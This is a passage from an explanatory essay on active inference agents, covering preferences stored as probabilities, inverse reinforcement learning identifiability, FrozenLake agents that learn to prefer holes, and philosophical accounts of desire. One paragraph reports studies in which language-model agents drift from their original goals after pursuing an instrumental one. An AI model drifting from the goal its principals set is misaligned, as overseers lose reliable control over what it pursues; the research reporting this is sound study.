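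The maximum occupancy agent tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. Its values follow the soft Bellman equation of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero, leaving only the entropy bonus. It avoids starvation because a dead agent can only stay where it is and so receives no further entropy bonus.

The active inference agent's behaviour depended on its inverse temperature, the number that multiplies G in the softmax. At 0.5 it roamed over most of the grid and survived for an average of 539 steps. At 10 it survived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of them at a single food source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote make their closest comparison at 0.8, where the two agents lived about equally long and chose actions about equally randomly. The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and stood on food 26% of the time,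 compared with 3.8 times and 41% for the active inference agent.

This looks odd for a framework whose supposed advantage is directed exploration. It happens because the agent gets unambiguous observations only at the food sources. Standing on one lowers ambiguity by 0.69 nats at every step, however much the agent already knows about it, so preference and ambiguity both keep the agent in the same place. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in an environment with more to learn.

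The comparison also depends on the penalty for dying, which the model specifies in two inconsistent ways. The preference distribution gives zero energy a probability of 10⁻⁶, which implies a total penalty of about 1,382 because death is permanent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote instead set the penalty at 100, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37. They did so because a penalty of 1,382 made the agent live much longer but move very little, while a penalty of zero led agents with a low inverse temperature to prefer being nearly dead to being full. The choice of 100 does not explain why the active inference agent travelled less, since 1,382 kept it even closer to its food. But the higher penalty would have changed the lifespans in the comparison, and someone who read only the preference distribution would overestimate how strongly the agent avoids death.

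Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) for the view that both agents maximize entropy under a constraint that keeps them alive, and that the main difference is whether the constraint is explicit. That difference would matter if both agents wrongly believed that the dead can still choose among all five actions. The active inference agent would still avoid starvation because its preference distribution gives zero energy a low probability. The maximum occupancy agent would have no reason to eat, since its apparent goal of staying alive came only from its beliefs about death.

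## Recovering a utility function from preferences stored as probabilities

The T-maze agent stores its preferences in the matrix C, which anyone with access to the agent's internals can read. One line of algebra converts those numbers into an ordinary utility function, but the same numbers can lead to different behaviour depending on how the agent scores its plans. Inferring the utility function is harder for an observer who sees only the agent's choices, and it requires some knowledge of the agent's beliefs.

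### From log-preferences to utilities

Suppose an agent chooses what a café radio plays each hour, and its preferred distribution gives music a probability of 0.8 and news 0.2. We can relate these numbers to a utility U(o) for each outcome o with the same conversion as for the entries in C:

P̃(o) = exp( λ U(o) ) / Z

Here λ is a positive number that sets the scale (the inverse of a temperature), and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

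ln P̃(o) = λ U(o) − ln Z

A log-preference is therefore a utility multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. The radio agent's log-preferences are −0.22 for music and −1.61 for news, so with λ = 1 the utility of music is 1.39 higher than that of news. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities can be rescaled and shifted in the same way, since multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant to them all never changes a choice. A preferred probability of zero corresponds to a utility of minus infinity, so the agent would give up anything to avoid the slightest risk of that outcome.

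Averaging over the outcomes that the agent forecasts under a plan π gives

−Σ Q(o | π) ln P̃(o) = −λ Σ Q(o | π) U(o) + ln Z

The left side is the cross-entropy, the average surprise of the forecast outcomes measured against the preferences. The sum on the right is the plan's expected utility. Since λ and Z are the same for every plan, the plan with the lowest cross-entropy also has the highest expected utility.

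Rosas and colleagues treat this as one case of what they call object duality. Since probabilities and payoffs enter an expected value in the same way, a modeller can exchange some or all of their roles without changing which plan is best. The crudest exchange is a complete swap. On the bridge, the courier has a 0.8 probability of arriving on time, with a payoff of 10, and a 0.2 probability of arriving late, with a payoff of 0. Dividing the payoffs by their sum turns them into "probabilities" of 1 and 0, and multiplying the old probabilities by 10 turns them into "payoffs" of 8 and 2. The expected value of the bridge is still 8 and that of the tunnel is still 6, so the courier still takes the bridge. The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation that produced her optimistic colleague is a partial exchange, and active inference uses a logarithmic one.

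Rosas and colleagues describe their framework as neutral between active inference and standard reinforcement learning. The algebra shows that a modeller can write a goal in either form. In their view, the duality leaves open the empirical questions of whether an animal's brain encodes its goals as prior probabilities and whether all perception and action reduces to inference. This supports the view that the notation is a convention, but it doesn't settle whether an agent has separate goals and beliefs.

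### Matching and maximizing

The translation holds for an agent that minimizes cross-entropy. Many versions of active inference instead minimize the KL divergence between the forecast and the preferred distribution, which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the forecast.

Let p be the share of hours in which the café radio plays music, and suppose the agent can set it to anything. The two quantities are:

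- Cross-entropy: 0.22p + 1.61(1 − p)
- KL divergence: p ln(p / 0.8) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.2)

The cross-entropy falls steadily as p rises, from 1.61 with no music to 0.22 with only music, so an agent that minimizes it always plays music. The KL divergence is also 0.22 when p is 1, but it falls to zero when p is 0.8, so an agent that minimizes it plays music for 80% of the hours and news for the rest. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 encode a utility for the first agent but are target frequencies for the second.

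The scale of a utility function is arbitrary for the maximizer, but for the matcher it determines how varied the outcomes should be. If we double λ, the preferred probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06. The maximizer still plays only music, but the matcher cuts the news from 20% of the hours to 6%.

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, ask whether an agent should match a desired distribution or just seek outcomes that have a high probability under it. They compare several methods on a choice between an action with a certain outcome and one with a random outcome. We can make the same comparison with two radio stations, one that plays only music and one that plays music 70% of the time and news 30%. Each method below starts with even odds on the stations and uses the same preferences of 0.8 and 0.2.

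| Method | How it scores a station | Chance of choosing the music-only station |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey conditioning | Draw a target outcome from the preferences, then infer which station produced it | 47% |
| Control as inference | Average the preferred probability of what the station plays | 56% |
| Expected utility with a softmax | Average the log-preference, then exponentiate | 60% |
| KL matching with a softmax | Exponentiate minus the KL divergence | 45% |

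Jeffrey conditioning and KL matching favour the mixed station, while the other two methods favour the station that plays only music. Gottwald and Braun object to Jeffrey conditioning because it selects a target by its desirability and ignores how likely the agent is to achieve that target. Control as inference weights each outcome's desirability by its probability.

The standard expected free energy adds a penalty for ambiguity to the KL divergence, which makes the preferences even harder to interpret. If the modeller treats the mixed station's output as noise that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, the station has an ambiguity of 0.61 nats, and the agent chooses the music-only station 60% of the time, as it would under expected utility. If the modeller instead treats the next programme as a hidden fact that listening reveals, the ambiguity is zero and the agent chooses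 the music-only station 45% of the time. Both models use the same preferences and the same forecast of what each station will play. Gottwald and Braun point out this reversal and conclude that whether a theory uses utilities or probabilities matters less than how it combines goals with predictions to choose actions.

An engineer who wants an active inference agent to pursue an existing reward therefore has to supply a number that the reward function doesn't contain. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that if the log-preferences are λ times the reward, the agent in effect maximizes

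reward + (1/λ) × information gain

When the agent can observe the state directly, the entropy of the next state replaces the information gain. The café's matcher plays music 80% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.9% of the time at λ = 5. A low λ makes the agent likely to neglect its task and gather information instead, as the T-maze agent did when it looked at an irrelevant coin rather than eating.

Wei also gives a reason to want some information bonus. A planner that doesn't account for its future observations undervalues informative actions, and the bonus partly corrects this. Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward such a planner loses relative to the best possible policy, and the limit is lower with the bonus than without it. This doesn't prove that the bonus always helps, because the actual losses could lie anywhere below the two limits. The theorem also assumes that the designer has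 already scaled the preferences so that information doesn't distract the agent, and that every step brings at least 2 nats of information, about as much as learning which of seven equally likely possibilities is true.

### Inferring the reward from choices

An observer who can't see the café agent's internal workings might record that it plays music 80% of the time. A matcher would do this, but so would a maximizer whose choices are partly random, such as an agent that picks each programme with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. To recover the utility function from this record, the observer has to assume a decision rule.

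Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Kalman posed an early version of this problem in 1964. If the agent always takes the best action, an observer learns little about its reward function. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. A soft-optimal agent is more informative because it sometimes takes worse actions, and how often it takes them shows how much worse they are.

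Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what a soft-optimal policy reveals. They assume that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, the temperature α and the discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of rewards one step later. With discounting added, the earlier equations for a soft-optimal policy become

α ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

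Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Substituting the second into the first and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V, the value of each state, which the policy does not determine. Replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward for which Q(s, a) equals α ln π(a | s) + v(s). Because the action probabilities sum to one, the soft maximum of these Q values is v(s), so v is a consistent value function and the policy is soft-optimal for this reward. The observer can therefore determine the reward only up to the choice of v.

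Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards.

For example, suppose a rat can spend each minute in a nest or at a running wheel, and always gets to the place it chooses. After each choice, the experimenter ends the session with a probability of 50%, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.5. The rat chooses each place half the time, wherever it is. With α = 1, both of these reward functions fit:

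| Choice | Indifferent rat | Wheel-loving rat |
|---|---|---|
| In the nest, stay | 0 | 0 |
| In the nest, go to the wheel | 0 | −0.5 |
| At the wheel, stay | 0 | 0.5 |
| At the wheel, go to the nest | 0 | 1 |

The wheel-loving rat gains 1 for each minute at the wheel but loses 0.5 whenever it chooses to be there next. Since it has only a 50% chance of getting another minute, its expected gain is also 0.5, and it has no reason to prefer either choice.

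### What a second environment adds

To tell the rats apart, the experimenter can make the sessions longer. If the chance of ending after each choice falls to 10%, the discount factor rises to 0.9. The indifferent rat still chooses the wheel 50% of the time, but the wheel-loving rat now chooses it 60% of the time, because it expects 0.9 in return for the 0.5 it gives up.

Cao and colleagues give the general condition for this to work. Write γ̃ and P̃(s′ | s, a) for the discount factor and transition probabilities of the second environment, and consider two functions of the state, w and w̃, that satisfy

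w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action. If this is possible only when at least one of the functions is constant, then the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour in one of the environments the same, known as potential shaping. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in these terms: the observer can't identify the reward if shaping it in one environment and shaping it in the other can produce the same new reward.

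The equation has to hold for every combination of state and action, so there are usually more constraints than unknowns, and two sufficiently different environments are enough. They are not enough if the agent's actions never affect the next state. For example, if someone else decides the order in which a shopper visits shops, the shopper's choices may reveal which goods they like best in each shop, but not which shop they like best. Watching the shopper on a second route chosen by someone else would not help.

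The environments also can't be too similar. If the experimenter raised the discount factor only to 0.52, the wheel-loving rat would choose the wheel 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing 50.5% from 50% takes about 40,000 choices, while distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 100. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating the policies can make the recovered reward unreliable when the equations are close to having more than one solution.

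A known deadline can replace a second environment. If each session lasts a fixed number of choices, with no discounting and nothing to gain afterwards, the wheel-loving rat chooses the wheel 62% of the time before the last choice. On the last choice, the figure drops to 38%, because the wheel would bring a penalty and nothing in return. Cao and colleagues prove that such changes over time can identify a reward that stays constant, provided the agent can reach every state and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

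*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an observer who can choose the agent's environments. If the observer can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If the agent always takes the best action, the scale of the reward still remains unknown.

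### Which ambiguities matter

Some uses of a reward function don't require knowing it exactly. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare the ambiguity that a data source leaves in the reward function with the ambiguity that a later use can tolerate. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. Someone who only wants a machine to behave well in the rat's original environment could use either reward function from the table, because both have the same optimal policies there.

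Reward functions that produce the same behavior in one environment can produce different behavior when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state that follows an action, so more reward functions fit the same behavior than in Cao and colleagues' setup, which assigns one reward to each state and action. In the earlier gamble, which pays 3 with a probability of 20%, the soft-optimal agent's expected reward is 0.6 and it gambles 40% of the time. An agent that values a win at −1 and a loss at 1 has the same expected reward, so it gambles just as often even though it prefers losing. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the agent that prefers winning gambles 85% of the time and the other only 14%.

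Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any expected value to an action. The result depends on allowing rewards for outcomes, but many ordinary goals involve such rewards, including the courier's fee for arriving on time. An observer can avoid the problem by watching the agent act under several sets of odds, or by knowing in advance which outcomes are likely to be rewarded.

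Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour reveals more. If the chance of preferring one piece to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the training of language models, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because they would always choose the better piece and so never show how much better it was. However, this advantage depends on people's mistakes following the formula precisely, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely fits such assumptions perfectly.

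Researchers in active inference face the same problem when they learn preferences from behaviour. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) argue that expected free energy can be treated as a negative value function, which connects active inference to reinforcement learning. They use this connection to learn a prior preference from experts instead of having a designer write one by hand, and present their experiments as evidence that the approach is possible. A learned preference that reproduces an expert's behaviour is useful for imitation, but the results on identifiability mean that the match alone doesn't show that the expert has that preference, since others could produce the same behaviour. Expected free energy adds a further difficulty, because an expert who seeks information may visit a place to learn something rather than because they like it there.

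### When the agent's beliefs are unknown too

The formula for the reward contains the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). An agent plans with the probabilities it believes, so an observer who uses the true ones will get the wrong reward if the agent is mistaken about them.

Suppose the rat's reward depends only on where it is, which rules out the earlier ambiguity. If the rat knows it always gets to the place it chooses, choosing each place half the time means it likes them equally. But a rat that believes its choices have no effect on where it goes will also choose each place half the time, however much it loves the wheel. Changing the length of the sessions doesn't help, because this rat would still choose at random.

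*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) proposes estimating the agent's reward, the dynamics it believes in and the real dynamics together. This can prevent the observer from treating a mistake as a preference, but it also adds unknowns. The rat's policy gives the observer only two independent numbers for estimating four possible rewards and four believed probabilities of reaching the wheel, one for each combination of place and choice. Data on where the rat goes reduces the number of unknowns only if we assume some link between the real probabilities and the rat's beliefs.

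Economists have long studied the same problem as dynamic discrete choice. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) says the defining challenge for economists who work with observational data is identification, the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that recovering the discount factor, the reward and the believed dynamics from a policy requires further restrictions. One such restriction is to assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data. This assumption would lead us to conclude that the rat with the false belief is indifferent to the wheel.

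Another option is to fix the goal and infer the beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) starts with training tasks in which the user's goal is known. It estimates how the user thinks the controls work, which may differ from how they really work, and then uses that estimate to infer the user's goals in new tasks. This assumes the user has the same beliefs in both sets of tasks.

In some settings the goal is obvious enough that no training tasks are needed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win and inferred how the players think different serves affect their chances. If a player also wanted to entertain the crowd with risky serves, the researchers would conclude that the player overestimates how often those serves succeed.

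## The FrozenLake agents that learned what to prefer

An observer who infers an agent's preferences from its choices must make assumptions about what the agent believes. An active inference agent can also infer preferences from its own behaviour. If nobody fills in C, its preference matrix, the agent can count how often each outcome occurs and treat the frequent ones as preferred. Sajid, Ball and colleagues built agents that do this, and some learned to prefer falling into a hole.

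### From counts to preferences

The agent keeps a count c(o) for each outcome o, usually starting at 1. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The preferred probability of an outcome is its share of the total:

P̃(o) = c(o) / Σ c(o′)

Whenever an outcome occurs, the agent adds a fixed amount, called the learning rate, to that outcome's count. Suppose the possible outcomes are a hole, a Frisbee and plain ice, each count starts at 1, and the learning rate is 1. After five episodes that each lead to a hole, the counts are 6, 1 and 1, so the agent gives the hole a preferred probability of 75% and the other two 12.5% each. Counts of 60, 10 and 10 would give the same percentages, but one more observation would change them much less.

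An active inference agent can learn about the world with the same arithmetic it uses to learn preferences. To learn A, the matrix of observation probabilities, it counts how often it makes each observation in each state.

### Holes and Frisbees

FrozenLake is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. In the version that Sajid, Ball and colleagues used, the lake is a 3 × 3 grid and the agent starts in the top left corner. One of two tiles, each three moves away, has a Frisbee and the other has a hole. An agent that reaches either tile stays there.

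With a log-preference of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, an active inference agent found the Frisbee almost every time. An agent with no preferences, and no way to learn any, reached the Frisbee in half of the episodes and the hole in the other half. It had no reason to favor either, because finding one reveals where the other is.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues then let agents learn in three ways. Agents that learned only about the lake kept exploring and took new routes in later episodes. Agents that learned only preferences, in a set-up run 10 times, came to prefer whatever they had repeatedly experienced, which was the hole in some trials and the Frisbee in others. Agents that learned both, in a set-up also run 10 times, began by exploring because every tile offered something to learn, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. The researchers describe the agent's conclusion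 as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

The paper treats such an agent as successful because active inference only requires a consistent pattern of behaviour. It argues that the outcomes an agent can achieve are the ones that keep it viable. Viability is a weak guarantee, because an animal can survive many outcomes that are bad for it. An animal that went hungry on most days of its first year would have counted hunger more often than fullness, so the rule would lead it to seek hunger.

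### How early accidents become lasting preferences

The agent's choices determine its counts, which determine its later choices. If the agent can reach either the hole or the Frisbee with certainty, has nothing left to learn about the lake, and scores only one step, each plan's expected free energy G is −ln P̃(o). The agent chooses plans in proportion to exp(−G), which here equals P̃(o), so it chooses each outcome in proportion to its count.

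This is the same process as Pólya's urn, a classic problem in probability. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

The agent chooses the hole in the first episode with probability 1/2. If it does, the counts become 2 and 1, and it chooses the hole again with probability 2/3. The probability of hole, hole, Frisbee is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. All three orders of two holes and one Frisbee have this probability, so the probability of exactly two holes in three episodes is 1/4. The probability of three holes is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4. In general, a particular order with k holes in n episodes has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. The probability of exactly k holes is the product of the two, which is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n.

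After 100 episodes, every total from 0 to 100 holes is therefore equally likely. The chance that the agent chose between 40 and 60 holes is 21%, compared with 96% for an agent that tossed a fair coin each time. In the long run, the share of holes settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The preference also becomes harder to change as episodes accumulate. The first episode moves the hole's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. If the agent has chosen the hole in 70 of 100 episodes, one more choice moves the share by less than a percentage point, and the final share has about a 95% chance of being within 9 points of 70%. C is therefore a good guide to the agent's eventual preference after 100 episodes, but a poor one after the first.

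The courier who used one number for her goal and her forecast promised on-time deliveries she couldn't make. The urn agent also uses one number for both, but its forecast is correct. At every stage, the hole's share of the counts is exactly the probability that the agent will choose the hole next. Comparing its predictions with what happens would therefore never reveal a problem, even though it acquired its preference by accident.

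An agent that favours the larger count more than proportionally eventually chooses only one outcome. Multiplying G by a precision greater than 1 has this effect. At a precision of 2, for example, the agent chooses in proportion to the squares of the counts. Thompson sampling also has this effect. The agent draws a set of preferences from the Dirichlet distribution, then chooses the outcome with the highest preference. The table shows how likely each kind of agent is to repeat its first outcome.

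| Times the first outcome has occurred in a row | In proportion to counts | In proportion to squared counts | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Chance of never choosing the other outcome | 0% | 54% | 58% |

The lake can strengthen the effect further because its agents keep separate counts for each time step, and an agent that falls into a hole at step 4 stays there until step 15. One such episode doubles the hole's count at 12 steps. If the agent then scored a plan over all 12, its preferences alone would favour the hole over the Frisbee by 2¹², or 4,096, to 1. This would explain how an agent could come to prefer the hole so quickly once it had little left to learn.

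### A lake that keeps changing

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar rule on a larger scale. Its agent, Pepper, first trained a neural network to predict a 16 × 16 version of the lake. The researchers then froze the network so that only Pepper's preferences could change. Pepper updated its counts after each episode and used Thompson sampling to turn them into preferences. In the main version, it counted the network's internal descriptions of Pepper's situation instead of holes and Frisbees.

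Ten agents each spent 50 episodes of 50 steps on the lake. The map either stayed the same or changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues measured exploration as the greatest distance from any point on an agent's path in one episode to the nearest point on its path in another.

On the fixed map, every agent settled in a small patch and stayed there episode after episode. When the map changed, the agents encountered new situations, spread their counts more widely and kept exploring. They explored most when it changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they again stopped exploring, and they learned to prefer two locations and went directly to whichever was closer to where they started.

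Some of this contrast has other causes. Agents on the fixed map always started in the same place, while agents on changing maps started somewhere new in each episode, which by itself makes their paths differ. Starting points can't explain the whole contrast, because agents whose map changed at every step also had varied starting points and still repeated their behaviour. However, an ordinary active inference agent that couldn't learn preferences also changed its behaviour as the map became less stable. The experiment shows that learned preferences can confine an agent to a small area, but it is weaker evidence that uncertain preferences cause exploration.

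What the agents counted also mattered. Other agents learned preferences over four categories of reward signal, with the reward itself removed. Most of the lake was neutral, so these agents mainly counted neutral tiles, and their preferences became precise whether or not the map changed.

In a three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles, three agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls. If they started next to a wall, they stayed there. This resembles the dark-room problem, because an agent that learns its expectations by counting will expect food or variety, and so leave a dark room, only if it has encountered them before.

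Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who lets the agent learn its own preferences gives up the only clear way to tell it what to do. They advise against using Pepper where people need control, as in autonomous vehicles, unless the agent first learns precise preferences under supervision.

### Later work on drifting preferences

There is still little research on how learned preferences change in active inference agents. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) lists only a few methods for learning preferences, including the two above and learning from experts. Torresan and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that designers generally have to specify preferences in advance, and they left Dirichlet learning to future work.

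*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, a recent paper, bears on the question indirectly. Its simulated agent changes the weight of its preferences as its needs change, but those preferences play no part in the rule by which it learns about the world. Compared with an agent whose preferences stayed uniform, it visited 7 to 12 percentage points fewer of the possible levels of needs such as hunger and thirst. It learned the levels it visited slightly better, but its model of all the levels together was worse. Goals can therefore shape beliefs by determining which evidence the agent collects, even when goals and beliefs have separate learning rules.

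Researchers have measured goal drift in agents built from language models, but there seems to be no comparable study of active inference agents. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had models pursue an instrumental goal before returning to their original one. All of them drifted more when they had spent longer on the instrumental goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that stating the original goal more clearly stopped the drift in GPT-5 mini, which suggests that some apparent drift comes from ambiguous instructions. These agents receive their goal in a written prompt, so their drift is weak evidence about preferences stored as counts.

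### The diner who likes what he always gets

Junker and colleagues, who ask more broadly whether active inference has room for desires, object to learning preferences by counting. They imagine an agent in an Italian village with a single restaurant. After trying every dish to learn what each tastes like, it orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than any other dish, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which raises the tally further. Eventually it concludes that it enjoys spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life.

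The agent's knowledge of how the dishes taste has no effect on what it comes to like. People can dislike a dish after one bite, grow tired of one they eat every day, and avoid pain without learning to. None of these preferences comes from learning to like whatever happens most often.

Junker and colleagues also argue that if an agent updates its preferences and beliefs from the same evidence with the same kind of rule, the two should converge. The agent could then no longer like one thing while expecting another. For example, a diner who longs for fish in a village that serves only spaghetti would come to prefer spaghetti after enough dinners.

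This is true of the agent's forecast of its own future, but not of everything it believes. The matrix A contains the probability of each observation in a given state, while C contains how often the agent has met each outcome overall. A hole-seeking agent and a Frisbee-seeking agent can agree completely about where the hole and the Frisbee are, so their goals are still separate from their beliefs about the lake. However, the counting rule does prevent a lasting preference for something the agent rarely gets.

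### Ways to loosen the link

Sajid and her co-authors could respond by giving the agent some innate preferences. If the Frisbee's count starts at 900 and the hole's at 100, the agent needs to meet 800 more holes than Frisbees before it becomes indifferent. An agent that chose in proportion to those counts would very probably stay within two percentage points of choosing Frisbees 90% of the time. Designers could also fix some preferences permanently and let the agent learn the rest. Fixed preferences suit body temperature and pain, but they don't explain how people acquire tastes, such as a taste for fish.

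Another option is to learn preferences more slowly than beliefs. In Pólya's urn with starting counts of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the long-run share of holes has a 95% chance of falling between about 29% and 71%. With a learning rate of 10, there is a 64% chance that one outcome takes more than 99% of the episodes. A low rate therefore makes early accidents matter less. But the preferences still move towards whatever happens most often, and if the agent favours the larger count more than proportionally, one outcome still eventually takes over.

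The agent could also forget old preferences. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) notes that accumulating counts make an agent's beliefs harder to change unless older counts decay. The same applies to preferences. When Sajid, Tigas and colleagues had five agents discard their old preferences every five episodes, the agents acquired and lost preferences even on a fixed map, and explored more consistently. Forgetting keeps preferences changeable, but it also makes them depend even more on recent experience.

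An agent can adapt quickly without relearning anything if its model already includes the possible changes. When Sajid, Ball and colleagues swapped the hole and the Frisbee partway through a test, a reinforcement learning agent that relied on counts took longer to recover after each swap. The active inference agent treated the Frisbee's location as a hidden state and recovered after one episode. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) applies a similar idea to preferences. Its agent has a few fixed sets of preferences, each attached to a hidden state, and mixes them according to the probability it assigns to each state. The agent's current preferences therefore depend on its beliefs, but frequent outcomes don't change the sets.

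Junker and colleagues favour a learning rule that isn't Bayesian. For example, the diner could add to a dish's preference count according to how good it tasted, while keeping an ordinary tally for predictions. If each of 30 plates of spaghetti adds 0.1 and a single plate of fish adds 5, the spaghetti's count rises by 3 and the fish's by 5. The diner now prefers fish but still expects spaghetti. However, the agent needs a source for the taste scores. These serve as a reward signal, which Sajid and her co-authors had set out to do without.

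## The thirsty agent and the contaminated water: what makes a state a goal

Junker and colleagues share their demand for a non-Bayesian learning rule with the philosopher Colin Klein. They retell the argument of his *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), which concerns an agent that has predictions but no desires. The agent predicts that it drinks water when it is thirsty. It never gives this prediction up, so when it is thirsty and hasn't drunk, it can remove the mismatch only by drinking. Then it learns that the water is contaminated, and it ought to stop predicting that it will drink. The prediction must therefore survive the evidence that the agent hasn't drunk, but change in response to the evidence that the water is contaminated.

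Suppose the agent keeps a tally of the thirsty hours in which it drank and those in which it didn't, starting at 99 to 1. It then goes 100 hours without water while crossing a desert. The tally is now 99 to 101, so the predicted chance of drinking has dropped from 99% to 49.5%, just when the agent needs water most. With a longer history, the prediction would drop less. If the tally starts at 9,900 to 100, the same crossing lowers the prediction only to 98%. But an agent with this longer history would barely respond to a warning that the water is contaminated. If it counts the warning as one more hour without drinking, its prediction falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

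A designer could add an exception, so that the agent predicts drinking unless the water is contaminated. Klein objects that the exceptions would never end. The water might belong to someone else, or the agent might have to fast before an operation, and just ten such conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. The designer would also have to foresee them all. Klein's earlier paper *What do predictive coders want?* similarly calls predictive solutions to the dark-room problem either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

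Klein instead gives the agent desires as well as beliefs. The agent can then keep its other beliefs and come to prefer bottled drinks to tap water. Klein follows the philosopher David Lewis, who held that what people believe never determines what they want: "Any values can go with any credences."

The agent's basic desires may not have changed, though. Suppose an agent scores plans by their average log-preference, as in the T-maze, ignoring the value of information. It assigns 3 to a quenched thirst, −6 to illness and −1 to a walk to the shop. While the tap water is safe, drinking it scores 3 and walking to the shop for a bottle scores 2. Once the agent believes that the tap water carries an 80% risk of illness, drinking it scores −1.8 and the bottle still scores 2, so the agent goes to the shop without changing any of its preferences. It also stops using tap water for tea and ice, without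 anyone having to write an exception for either. The case is therefore a better argument for judging plans by a separate standard than for letting the agent revise its desires.

### Anscombe's shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, and he should go back for butter. If the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the detective's list, and the detective should correct it. The detective's list has the direction of fit of a belief, and the shopper's has that of a desire.

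In a 1987 paper on the Humean theory of motivation, the view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, Michael Smith turned this into a claim about how mental states behave. Roughly, a shopper's belief that there is butter in the basket tends to disappear when the shopper sees that there isn't any, while a desire for butter in the basket tends to persist and disposes the shopper to get some. Smith counts both the persistence and the disposition to act as part of what makes a state a desire.

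Anscombe's two lists can be identical word for word, so their wording doesn't determine which is an instruction and which is a record. The same is true of probability distributions. A doctor might forecast a 99% probability that a patient's blood sodium will be normal tomorrow, and an engineer might build the same distribution into a pump that adds salt to a drip. If the patient's sodium is low, the doctor revises the forecast and the pump adds salt.

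Writers on active inference often describe preferences as prior beliefs. Junker and colleagues argue that "belief" in this technical sense means only a probability distribution over states. Whether it functions as a belief or a desire in the ordinary sense depends on how the rest of the agent uses it. In a 2013 commentary on predictive processing, Nicholas Shea made the related point that perception and action may involve the same computations but differ in their direction of fit. We still need to explain why an agent revises one prediction and acts on another, and the usual explanation is the precision of each prediction.

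### Desire as a kind of prediction

Andy Clark argued in 2020 that predictions are enough to explain desire. In Junker and colleagues' summary, Clark treats a desire as a prediction of what the agent would observe if it had already acted. A thirsty agent predicts the taste of water, and because this prediction is not yet true, the agent drinks to make it true. The strength of the desire is the precision of this prediction relative to the agent's other predictions.

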